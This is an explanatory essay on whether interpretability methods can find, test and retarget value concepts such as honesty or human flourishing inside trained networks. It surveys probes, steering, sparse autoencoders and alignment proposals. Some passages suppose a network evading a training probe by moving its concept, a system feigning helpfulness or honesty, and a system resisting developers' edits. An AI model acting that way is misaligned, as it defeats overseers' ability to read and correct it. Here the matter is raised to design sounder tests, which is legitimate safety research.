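# Can interpretability tools find a specific value concept inside a trained neural network?

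## What finding a value concept in a network would mean

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A large language model has billions of them. The people who train a network choose its size, its training data and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they do not choose what any particular weight comes to represent, and nothing in the finished network is labeled. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a network's internals to work out what it has learned and how it produces its outputs.

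A value concept is a network's internal representation of something people value, such as honesty, fairness or human flourishing. Language models learn from human writing, where honest characters and liars go on to say different things, so a model that predicts text well has probably formed some representation of honesty. A network can represent a value without pursuing it, just as a historian can understand chivalry without being chivalrous. The question is whether researchers can find a chosen value concept in a mature network, show that the network's behavior depends on it, and change how much influence the concept has. A mature network is one whose main training is over and whose concepts have already formed.

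Developers currently shape a model's conduct largely by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. Naseem (2026) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that this gives limited insight into whether a model has taken on the desired values or merely learned to imitate them. A rater's approval is a proxy, a crude signal that correlates with the desired concept and that a developer can compute without locating the concept in the network. A developer who could locate the concept might not need the proxy, and might also be able to retarget the system, which means pointing its planning or valuation at a different internal concept.

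### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the list at each position separately. Neither block replaces the list. Each reads it, computes an update and adds the update on. If h is the list and the subscript counts layers, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

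h₁ = h₀ + (attention update) + (feed-forward update),

and so on up the stack. This running total is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it as a shared memory that the blocks keep updating. Because the blocks add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, and a concept that the network works out a third of the way up may still be legible at two thirds.

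An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token of the input. A researcher therefore has to choose a layer, and either pick a token or average over several. These choices are easy to overlook in a paper, but they can decide the result. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) averaged over all the tokens of a short story from the fiftieth onwards, because the story's emotion should be apparent by then. They took most of their results from a layer about two thirds of the way up the network.

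### From single neurons to directions

A neuron is a single unit of the network, and it outputs one number for a given input. There usually isn't one neuron for honesty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A network can still keep its concepts apart by using combinations of neurons. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

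The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effect in very small networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Each colour can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a flat sheet, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. When only red is present, it scores 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, and a rule that ignores negative scores recovers the colour exactly. When red and blue occur together, each scores only 0.5. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

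Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much superposition and other causes each contribute in a trained model. Either way, looking at neurons one by one is likely to miss a concept that the network has spread over many of them.

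Most researchers look instead for a direction. Just as three numbers specify a point in three-dimensional space, an activation of several thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in that space. How far the point lies along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one activation as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once, so a single input can score high on "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn". The activation is approximately a sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a concept's direction and each α is the strength of that concept on this input.

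The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some transformers arrange in a circle. It also lists many concepts that do behave like directions in particular models, including truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The weaker claim, that some concepts are directions, is hard to refute because its defenders can attribute any failure to testing the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset for every such claim. "Language models represent honesty linearly" is too vague by that standard, as are many claims in the literature.

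### Tools for reading and changing a concept

A concept direction is a direction along which one can read or change a concept. The simplest way to get one is the difference in means. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a researcher runs two sets of texts through the network, one with honesty present and one without. The average activation is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) with honesty and (0.1, 0.1, 0.0) without it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (0.8, 0.0, 0.4). The middle entry is zero because that neuron was equally active on average for both sets.

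The score of a new activation is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. An activation of (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.0 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.68. The honest average scores 0.88 and the other average scores 0.08, so the new text is above the midpoint of 0.48, on the honest side. Real experiments differ mainly in scale. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

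A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a labelled concept from activations. Like a direction found by averaging, it has one weight per neuron, but training adjusts those weights to best separate the labelled examples. The probe can therefore rely on any small signal that happens to separate them. The term is used loosely, and Astral Codex Ten, for example, applies it to directions found by averaging.

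Steering means adding a concept direction to a network's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Adding the direction above to an activation of (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) gives (1.0, 0.5, 0.5) and raises the honesty score from 0.20 to 1.00. The later layers then compute from the altered activations. Researchers usually add a multiple of the direction and choose its size by trial and error.

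Ablation instead removes or suppresses something to see what depends on it. The standard way to ablate a direction is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it. For the activation (0.7, 0.9, 0.3), dividing the score of 0.68 by the direction's squared length, 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, gives 0.85. Subtracting 0.85 times the direction leaves (0.02, 0.9, −0.04), which scores zero. Researchers can also ablate single neurons, attention heads or whole layers.

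Unlike these tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to choose a concept first. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training penalises the squared error between the original activation and the version rebuilt from the dictionary. It also penalises the total size of the active entries, which pushes most entries to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions with a fixed limit commonly allow between 32 and 150 active entries at a time. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, though some authors use "feature" for any internal representation of a concept. Features are unnamed at first. A person or another model names each one after looking at the inputs that activate it most, and the name may be wrong.

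An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Barez and colleagues describe one training method, LatentQA. Researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris, and save the activation at the end of that instruction. They then train the verbalizer to answer questions about the saved activation, such as how the assistant is going to write. The plain English output is very convenient but also risky, because a verbalizer can reconstruct the original text from the activation and then guess the answer from the text, as any reader of the transcript could. Barez and colleagues regard this failure as severe and widespread in existing verbalizers.

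### Representing honesty, attributing it and being governed by it

"The model has the value of honesty" can mean at least three things. One is that the model represents honesty, meaning that its activations differ in some regular way between material that involves honesty and material that doesn't. Nearly any capable language model will do this, presumably including one that lies.

It can also mean that the model attributes honesty to someone, such as a witness in a court transcript, the user who is typing, or the assistant character whose lines the model produces. Sofroniew and colleagues showed the difference for emotions, using passages that describe two people with different feelings and then refer back to each of them. In the later layers, the emotion of the person just mentioned became active again, while the other person's stayed low. They also wrote prompts in which the user's mood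 should differ from the assistant's. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings just before the reply (r = 0.11). The same directions represented both speakers' emotions, so only the position in the text showed whose emotion a high score reflected.

The third meaning is that honesty is a governing value, a value concept that shapes what the network itself chooses to do. Reading activations cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what would happen if the concept were stronger or weaker. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a suitable experiment, though again with emotions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between 64 activities in every possible pairing and converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Then they steered with an emotion direction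 on the words that described half of the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. Steering therefore influenced the model's own preferences, though the experiment tested only stated preferences between one-line descriptions. An equivalent experiment for honesty would need situations in which lying gives the model an advantage.

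Even if a network's choices depend on its concept of honesty, that alone would not show that honesty is a value governing them. A con artist needs a good grasp of honesty to seem honest. Similarly, a network that deceives its users might use its concept of honesty to work out what a truthful answer would look like, and ablating the concept would make it a clumsier deceiver. To call honesty a governing value in the sense people care about, researchers have to show that strengthening the concept makes the network's choices more honest.

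### Five tests

Evidence that somebody has found a value concept varies in strength. The weakest kind is the *reading test*, which a probe or a direction passes if it can be used to detect the concept in examples it was not fitted to. A flexible enough classifier can pass by memorising quirks, so one safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Barez and colleagues call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. If a probe gets 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 on random ones, the 90 is little evidence that the probe has found the concept. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the network may represent the concept in a form that the probe cannot detect.

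The *specificity test* checks whether the reading follows the intended concept rather than something that tends to accompany it. In the three-neuron example, suppose that a merely polite text produces the activation (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). It scores 0.68, the same as the earlier text, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Researchers look for such confusions by changing one thing in an input and keeping the rest the same. Sofroniew and colleagues used a message from a user who feels great after taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. The reading for "terrified" was clearly higher in the later layers at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, so it was following the meaning of the situation rather than the cheerful mood of the words.

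The *dependence test* requires the researcher to intervene. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and probing cannot show use, because a network can carry information that its later layers never use. Barez and colleagues give scores for measuring dependence. Necessity is the share of a behaviour that disappears under ablation. If a model answers honestly on 80 per cent of test questions before the ablation and 20 per cent after it, the necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Sufficiency is the share that survives when the researcher leaves only the candidate part active and replaces everything else with reference values. A causal version of specificity divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours measured. If ablation lowers honest answering by 40 points, and courtesy and arithmetic by 10 points each, the score is 40/60,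 or about 0.67. All these scores need a comparison with ablating random parts of the same size, since any damage tends to make a model worse at most things.

A null result is weak evidence here, because the network may hold the same information twice. A positive result also has limits. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that this does not imply the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

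The *transfer test* requires both the reading and the dependence to hold on inputs unlike those the researcher started from. It catches findings that look solid on held-out examples. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one probe to detect which of 15 emotions a character was feeling, including hidden emotions. On held-out examples, it scored between 71 and 83 per cent in four kinds of dialogue and 39 per cent in a fifth, against a chance rate of under 7 per cent. But when they ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably fitted quirks of its training dialogues. For values, the gap between held-out accuracy and performance on unfamiliar inputs could easily be wider, because no labelled examples exist for the cases people worry about, such as a very capable system in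 a situation nobody anticipated.

The *pressure test* is the hardest to pass. It requires the reading and the dependence to hold even when the network is optimised against the reading. Suppose a developer penalises a network during training whenever the reading indicates dishonesty. Training then favours any change that lowers the penalty without hurting performance. The network could become honest, for example, or it could keep the concept and store it elsewhere. In the three-neuron example, a network that had moved its concept to the middle neuron might represent a text full of that concept as (0.1, 0.9, 0.0). This scores 0.08 on the old direction, the same as a text without the concept. Rewarding a high honesty score also fails, because the network can raise the score on every text, whether or not honesty is present. Astral Codex Ten argues that a finished network cannot move a concept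 so easily, but may still compensate for a blocked one by using neighbouring concepts that the probe missed.

A reading has to pass the pressure test if it will be used as a training target. It may not have to if it is used only to monitor a model, provided that nothing in training or selection responds to the monitor.

### Searching for a named concept and taking an inventory

The tools also differ in whether the researcher names the concept before or after searching the network. In a targeted search, the researcher names the concept first, collects examples of it and looks for what corresponds to them in the network. In exploratory discovery, the researcher lists what the tool finds in the network and then names it. Barez and colleagues assign SAEs to exploratory discovery, for which they were designed, and consider linear probes and other methods that use labels more direct when the concept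 is already chosen. Looking for honesty or human flourishing in a network is a targeted search, although exploratory discovery can supply candidates for it.

An inventory may have no entry for the wanted concept, or may spread it over several entries. It may also turn up units that matter to the network but match no concept people have a word for, a possibility that Barez and colleagues consider underexplored. A targeted search, by contrast, always returns a direction, because subtracting two averages produces one whatever the two sets of texts were. How useful that direction is depends on how well the researcher understands which distinctions the network makes.

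Lee and colleagues recount a case that shows how much this can matter. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent, because the model represented the board in terms of whose turn it was. The first result alone could have led someone to conclude that the model did not represent the board in any simple way. Othello has a correct board to check against, so that mistake was easy to notice, but a researcher looking for honesty has only their own labels. If a network sorts the same material differently, say by whether the listener would be upset to discover it, a probe for honesty could give mediocre results even though the network clearly represents a closely related concept.

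## Arguments about locating a concept after training

The researchers who probed the Othello network had a trained network and board positions whose correct description they already knew. Much of the disagreement about finding values inside networks is about who has those two things, and when. The main arguments come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, and most appeared in essays between 2022 and 2024.

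### A concept with no address

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner made an argument about human evolution that also applies to AI. Suppose a developer wants an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a detailed model of the world that includes a concept of a tree, so the developer might write a goal function that looks up the concept and counts how many trees the AI believes there are. But the developer has to write that function before training, when the concept doesn't exist yet. Nobody can say in advance which circuits will encode it or in what form, and Turner calls such information inaccessible.

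The human genome is in the same position as the developer. Most people fear death, but to wire in that fear directly, genes would have to specify a circuit that recognises when a person is thinking about death. Each brain learns the concept of death for itself and probably doesn't form it at a predictable place. Turner concluded that the genome cannot build such a detector, or one for thinking about one's family or about cheating on a partner. It can build detectors that work on the senses, because their wiring is predictable. For example, genes could specify a circuit that takes signals from the retina, responds to cute faces and triggers a reward.

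Turner concluded from this that either the problem is soluble for AI and evolution has already solved it, or evolution solved it in a way that AI developers can't copy, or the genome cannot refer directly to the great majority of the interesting things people think about. He favoured the last option, and after some wavering put the chance that genes directly access several such mental events at 3 per cent. If he is right, simple rewards and learning were enough to produce people who care about their families, without anything having to locate the concept of a family. Jacob Cannell chose the first option, arguing that evolution uses proxy matching, in which a crude innate detector guides learning until a learned circuit takes over.

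Turner used congenital blindness to argue against one defense of the direct-wiring story, that concepts form at predictable positions relative to one another. Edge detectors form in a known region of the visual cortex and shape detectors form further on, so the concept of a person might always form in the same place relative to both. But the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would connect to the wrong place. Blind people would then lack that circuit's contribution to caring about others, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does.

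Blind people still have a concept of a person. Their example shows that the same concept can be in different places in different brains, which is a problem only for methods that depend on its location.

### Before training and after it

Turner's essay mostly defends the claim that nobody can write a detector for a learned concept before it is learned. He also claimed that it is hard to find the concept by scanning a trained network, and he thought the reasons were very similar. They are different, because after training the developer has the network and can show it labelled examples.

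Suppose that two networks with three neurons each have learned to recognise trees. Network A's average activation is (0.8, 0.1, 0.2) on pictures with trees and (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) on pictures without them. Network B's averages are (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The instruction "read neuron 1", written before training, works for A but not for B. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0.7, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, 0.8) for B, which identifies the neuron that responds to trees in each network. A developer can choose this procedure before training without knowing which neuron that will be, then test the result on new pictures and start again if it is wrong.

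The search may still fail, because a network might lack the concept or hold it in a form that averaging does not detect. Labelled examples of honesty are also much harder to find than pictures of trees. Only experiments can show how serious these difficulties are, and not knowing the concept's location before training does not affect them. Turner himself later helped to find a representation of the goal inside a maze-solving network.

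One reply to Turner held that even a genome could use examples. It could encode the equivalent of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain matured, connect its own circuitry to whichever neuron responded most strongly to all ten. The pictures could identify the tree concept without defining it, as long as they fit it better than anything else the brain had learned. For death, the genome might target a concept of something that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves its victims powerless. This would work even for people who believe in ghosts, since they accept that the dead have much less influence than the living.

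Turner doubted that the genome could reach those supporting concepts either. Another critic noted that children often need to be told that death isn't a long sleep, and that people could come to dread death simply because it would take away everything else they value. These are reasonable objections to an explanation based on genes, but they have much less force against a researcher who can collect thousands of examples and test them on the network in question.

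The person who made the reply worried instead that more powerful AI systems may stop using human concepts. People treat a coin toss as a matter of chance because they can't predict the result. A system that could model the coin's spin and the air currents would predict it and have little use for the idea of a 50 per cent chance. If human flourishing is also a concept that is useful only to minds of limited power, a sufficiently capable system might have no single concept that fits the examples.

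### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) that researchers who find the right concept in a network should make it the system's goal. His strategy, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that the network has formed a concept of whatever its developers want it to pursue, such as human values or what the user intends. It also assumes that the network contains a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. Satellite navigation is a simple example, since it can plan a route to any address without being reprogrammed.

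If both assumptions hold, the procedure is to find the concept, find the search process, and then rewire the search process or set its input so that it aims at the concept.

Wentworth's main argument for the strategy is that it removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained on one objective will pursue another that happened to do well during training. If developers can write the objective in directly, it doesn't matter which one training would have produced. The outer alignment problem, choosing an objective that people would be happy to see a powerful system pursue, remains just as hard.

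He acknowledged several weaknesses. The network may have no ready-made concept for the target, in which case researchers would have to express it using concepts the network does have. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". Developers would probably have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, starting while the search process was only partly formed, or the system might become misaligned before the first correction. He also didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

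One of two objections that Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* was that retargeting needs very good interpretability tools, while other safety methods can benefit from poor ones. In debate, for example, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, one debater can point out that the other seems to be thinking about how to synthesise pathogens, even if the tools show only which neurons are active.

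Shah also doubted that capable systems will contain a general search process, because search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans. Changing how the model chooses among them wouldn't change which plans it considers.

Wentworth replied that search can work without trying every option. A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm, explores the most promising routes first, using an estimate of the remaining distance. One way to get an estimate is to ignore a constraint. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and the same method works wherever the exit is. Wentworth expects trained networks to contain general methods for producing such estimates, along with some shortcuts that depend on the environment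 but not on the goal.

Shah then distinguished two designs. If the whole system is a single search for one fixed goal, training will fill it with shortcuts that help only with that goal. If the system uses search as a tool for one task after another, the choices that matter happen in the part that sets the tasks. Wentworth meant the second design, in which the system breaks a problem into subproblems and searches for a solution to each. Researchers would retarget only the outermost search, so the system could still set its own subgoals. As evidence that minds can work this way, he listed some of an acquaintance's work tasks from a couple of years, including building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, but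 he still expected search to play a minor role in real systems.

Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to illustrate how retargeting might make an AI less capable. Stockfish searches through possible moves, but much of its strength comes from specialised rules for judging which positions are winning and from tables of solved endgames. If someone retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the rules and tables would be useless. A retargeted AI might similarly pursue human values less effectively than its rivals pursued their original goals. A defender of the strategy replied that any system general enough to be dangerous must cope with unfamiliar tasks, and that pursuing human values clumsily might suffice if developers retargeted all the systems that mattered.

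The existence of a search process also doesn't guarantee that the system has an ultimate goal to overwrite. A critic of Wentworth's research plan for 2025 accepted that a person can work on a maths problem for ten minutes for no deep reason. It doesn't follow that the brain has a slot for the person's purpose in life, where a surgeon could write "prove the Riemann hypothesis". The person's other drives, habits and principles would soon take over again, because values are spread across the whole mind. Wentworth's list of work tasks is evidence that people accept temporary goals, but an employee who ships books by Christmas doesn't usually come to value shipping books above everything else.

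### Byrnes's plan for human flourishing

In March 2023, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, described a plan for a system that has a place to write a value. The system is a model-based reinforcement learner, which means that it is trained by reward and builds a world model to predict the results of its actions. A separate part, the value function, scores how good each thought or plan seems, and the system pursues the plans that score well. A developer can therefore edit the scores that the value function assigns to concepts without changing the concepts themselves in the world model.

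Byrnes compares the edit to what happens when a person's hero declares that the moon is the most wonderful thing there is. The person might start collecting moon-themed trading cards, apply to train as an astronaut, and strongly oppose anyone who planned to blow the moon up. In his simplified account, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

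Each v is the value of one concept, and each w is that concept's share of the thought. If the moon makes up half of the thought of hanging a moon poster, raising the moon's value from 0 to 10 raises the value of that plan by 5. Editing the value of one concept therefore changes the value of every plan that involves it.

To apply this to human flourishing, developers would first train the system on a large amount of human language so that it formed the concept. They could then show it videos of people saying "human flourishing" and record which neurons became active. Further interpretability work would have to confirm that this activity represented flourishing and not just talk of flourishing. Finally, they would edit the value function to give the activity a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

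If every other value is set to zero, the system might neglect to recharge its batteries. It could in principle work out that a charged battery helps it promote human flourishing, but a system with limited knowledge can't realistically work out everything from first principles. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the system learns to value whatever proves useful. The value function would not distinguish those useful things from flourishing itself, so the system might eventually pursue them instead of flourishing. He thinks it is reasonable to hope that flourishing would keep the higher value, because the useful things would inherit only some of its value.

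Byrnes calls the plan mediocre because he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. He has no strong reason to think it would fail either, and in 2023 he had nothing better to suggest. He finds it very hard to predict what a highly capable system would do with the concept of human flourishing, which is a loose bundle of associations. The system might try to stop people from enhancing themselves, since enhanced humans fit the concept less well. As it learned more, the associations might no longer fit together, and developers would not control which ones it kept. Timing is also a problem, because developers have to intervene after the concept has formed but before the system is willing and able to resist them.

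He picked human flourishing partly because a researcher can trigger the concept from outside. Developers might prefer the system to value something like "I am being helpful and accepting correction", but an agent's own intentions are harder to elicit. To find the activity for that thought, they would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, and a system that was helpful only as a tactic would behave in the same way. Honesty has the same problem. A story about an honest witness will probably activate a network's concept of honesty, but for a governing value, a researcher needs the activations from when the network itself is being honest, which the story won't provide.

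The plan doesn't apply directly to language models, which have no separate value function when they run. Steering is the nearest equivalent, and Sofroniew and colleagues used it to change Claude's preferences between activities. But the model had no component that held only preferences, so they added their directions to activations that the model also used for everything else.

### Choosing a goal from what the network has learned

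In January 2024, Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, argued that Wentworth's and Byrnes's plans are versions of one approach, which he called goal selection from learned knowledge. Developers would let the network learn by whatever method works best, pause training, and choose one of its existing concepts as the goal, instead of building up a goal by rewarding behaviour. Herd also included agents built on language models, because their developers can state a goal in words and rely on the model's understanding of those words.

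Herd compares the task to teaching an alien what kindness means. If the alien saw many examples of people helping each other, it might conclude that the lesson was about charity, which it looks down on. A teacher who could read the alien's mind could wait until it thought of kindness and then say "that". Herd also expects prediction to produce better concepts than reward does, because a network that predicts the world gets detailed information about what happened, whereas a reward is a single number for how well things went.

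A commenter objected that rewarding a language model may also do little more than select among things it already knows. Herd agreed and suggested that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name. On this view, training by reward also selects a goal, but the developers can't see which one. Herd conceded that the meaning of a chosen concept can change if any part of the network keeps learning. Partly for that reason, he prefers a modest goal, such as doing what the operators mean and checking with them, rather than human flourishing.

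A month later, a researcher who writes as Jozdien discussed that difficulty as the pointer resolution problem. An 18th-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask whether animals have souls. The altruist cares about something real, perhaps whether animals can suffer, but can only ask about it using the idea of a soul, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer. A network learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of flourishing might be precise enough for predicting text but too vague for unfamiliar decisions. A system with that concept as its goal would probably behave well for a while. Once it learned finer distinctions, it would have to decide what the old concept referred to, and several answers might fit equally well.

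Developers couldn't solve this just by writing a precise definition of their own, because retargeting can only use concepts the network already has. Jozdien suggested retargeting at every step of training, so that the target concept becomes more precise as the system becomes more capable. Wentworth had also suggested retargeting during training, but to stop a bad goal from taking hold first. Jozdien's version loses some of the appeal of searching a finished network, because developers would need a good definition of the target from the start, since training on a poor one would be risky.

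### Whether different networks form the same concepts

These plans all depend on the network having a concept close enough to the human one. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) quotes Wentworth's statement of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same high-level concepts. If that is true, human-labelled examples should fit some concept in the network fairly well. Developers would then need less data to specify a target, if their interpretability tools were good enough to find it.

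In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Researchers can test part of this hypothesis by giving two networks the same inputs and checking whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. They don't compare the networks neuron by neuron because the neurons don't correspond.

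Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence was an effect of network size. Common measures that combine the similarities between all inputs give a positive score even to unrelated networks. This baseline score grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of neurons in a layer and n is the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks also look more alike, because researchers often report only the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are much more likely to produce a high score by chance.

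To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs for one network, so that its activation for each input was paired with the other network's activation for a different input. Any similarity that remained after the shuffling was due to chance. They repeated this many times and counted only similarity above the level that chance usually reaches. Most of the convergence on the overall measures then disappeared.

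Gröger and colleagues found significant agreement between networks, even between vision and language models, about which inputs are near each other, but not about how far apart they are. To measure agreement about neighbours, researchers list the k inputs nearest to a given input in each network and count how many appear on both lists. With n inputs in total, the share expected to overlap by chance is k/(n − 1), or 1 per cent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, however large the networks are.

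Other work fits this result. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only when researchers measure the overlap of neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that networks share structure more than geometry, and it reports the same pattern with distances that allow for the curvature of the space. These findings are mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a value concept. If one network groups honest statements together, others may well do the same, and a search starting from labelled examples could find the grouping in each. But there is little reason to expect a direction from one network to work unchanged in another.

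Models may also share a concept without using it in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models at layers before and after they reach a decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' similarity was 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it, so they encoded the problems similarly but worked towards their answers differently. Gröger and colleagues found that scores on this scale are inflated, though inflation from model size is unlikely to explain such a large drop within the same models. If values follow this pattern, two models could have matching concepts of honesty but differ greatly in how much honesty governs what they do.

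Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers compare networks concept by concept. But most features differ between separately trained SAEs, even when only their random starting points differ, so a mismatch between two dictionaries may have nothing to do with the networks. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with about a billion weights. All four models share the dictionary's features, but each has its own mapping from activations to those features and back.

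The shared dictionary rebuilt the activations almost as well as a separate SAE for each model, retaining 96.6 per cent of the variance that the separate SAEs could explain. A feature's strength also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as it did when Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs and matched their features afterwards. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because training rewarded the dictionary for rebuilding each model's activations from the other models' features. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for these four models. However, descriptions of the features still carried over from one model to another, even though training didn't directly reward a feature for meaning the same thing in each model.

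Networks can also agree on a concept that differs from the human one, especially when they have learned from similar text. One critic of Wentworth's plan expects values to be an exception to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The critic argues that love and humour are natural concepts for people because of how human minds work, and that an AI with a different design would have less use for them. Language models do need these concepts to predict human writing, but a version as rough as the altruist's idea of a soul might be enough.

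## Why the same evidence can fit several concepts

Even if a network has a concept of human flourishing that matches the human one, a researcher still has to find it among everything else the network represents, usually by supplying examples. Byrnes's plan relied on videos of people saying "human flourishing", but those videos would also activate a concept of someone speaking about flourishing, and perhaps one of motivational speakers. Labelled examples can't separate a concept from whatever else varies with it in those examples. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't solve this identification problem, because several concepts would still fit them equally well.

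### A direction that mixes two concepts

Let a be a network's direction for flourishing and b its direction for talk about flourishing. For simplicity, assume that the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that each concept is either fully present in an example or absent. All of the researcher's positive examples involve flourishing and none of the negative ones do, but 90 per cent of the positives also contain talk about flourishing, compared with 10 per cent of the negatives.

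The average positive activation is then a + 0.9b and the average negative one is 0.1b, plus whatever the two groups share. The difference in means is

d = a + 0.8b.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Since d has length √(1² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.28, its cosine is 1/1.28 ≈ 0.78 with flourishing and 0.8/1.28 ≈ 0.62 with talk. The researcher wanted a direction for flourishing, but d is nearly as close to talk.

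The reading test doesn't reveal this. An example with both concepts scores 1.8 along d, one with only flourishing scores 1, one with only talk scores 0.8, and one with neither scores 0. With the cutoff at 0.9, midway between the two groups' averages, the direction classifies every example correctly, including new ones from the same source.

Steering with d is less precise. Adding it once to an activation adds one unit of flourishing and 0.8 units of talk. A model steered this way might favour plans that help people live well, but it would also bring up the subject much more often. A researcher who judged the result by how often the model mentioned flourishing would count this as a success.

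The mixture becomes more serious if a developer makes d the system's goal. Suppose the system can produce two units of talk with the effort needed for one unit of flourishing. The talk scores 1.6 and the flourishing scores 1, so a system that maximises the score will produce talk instead of flourishing.

### Examples that pull the concepts apart

If talk appears in a share p of the positives and a share q of the negatives, the difference in means is a + (p − q)b. The examples can still contain talk, because it cancels out when it is equally common in both groups.

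Suppose the researcher started with 100 positives and 100 negatives. They could add 80 positives about people who live well and never discuss it, and 80 negatives that are speeches about flourishing given to miserable people. Talk about flourishing would then appear in 90 of the 180 examples in each group, and the difference in means would be exactly a.

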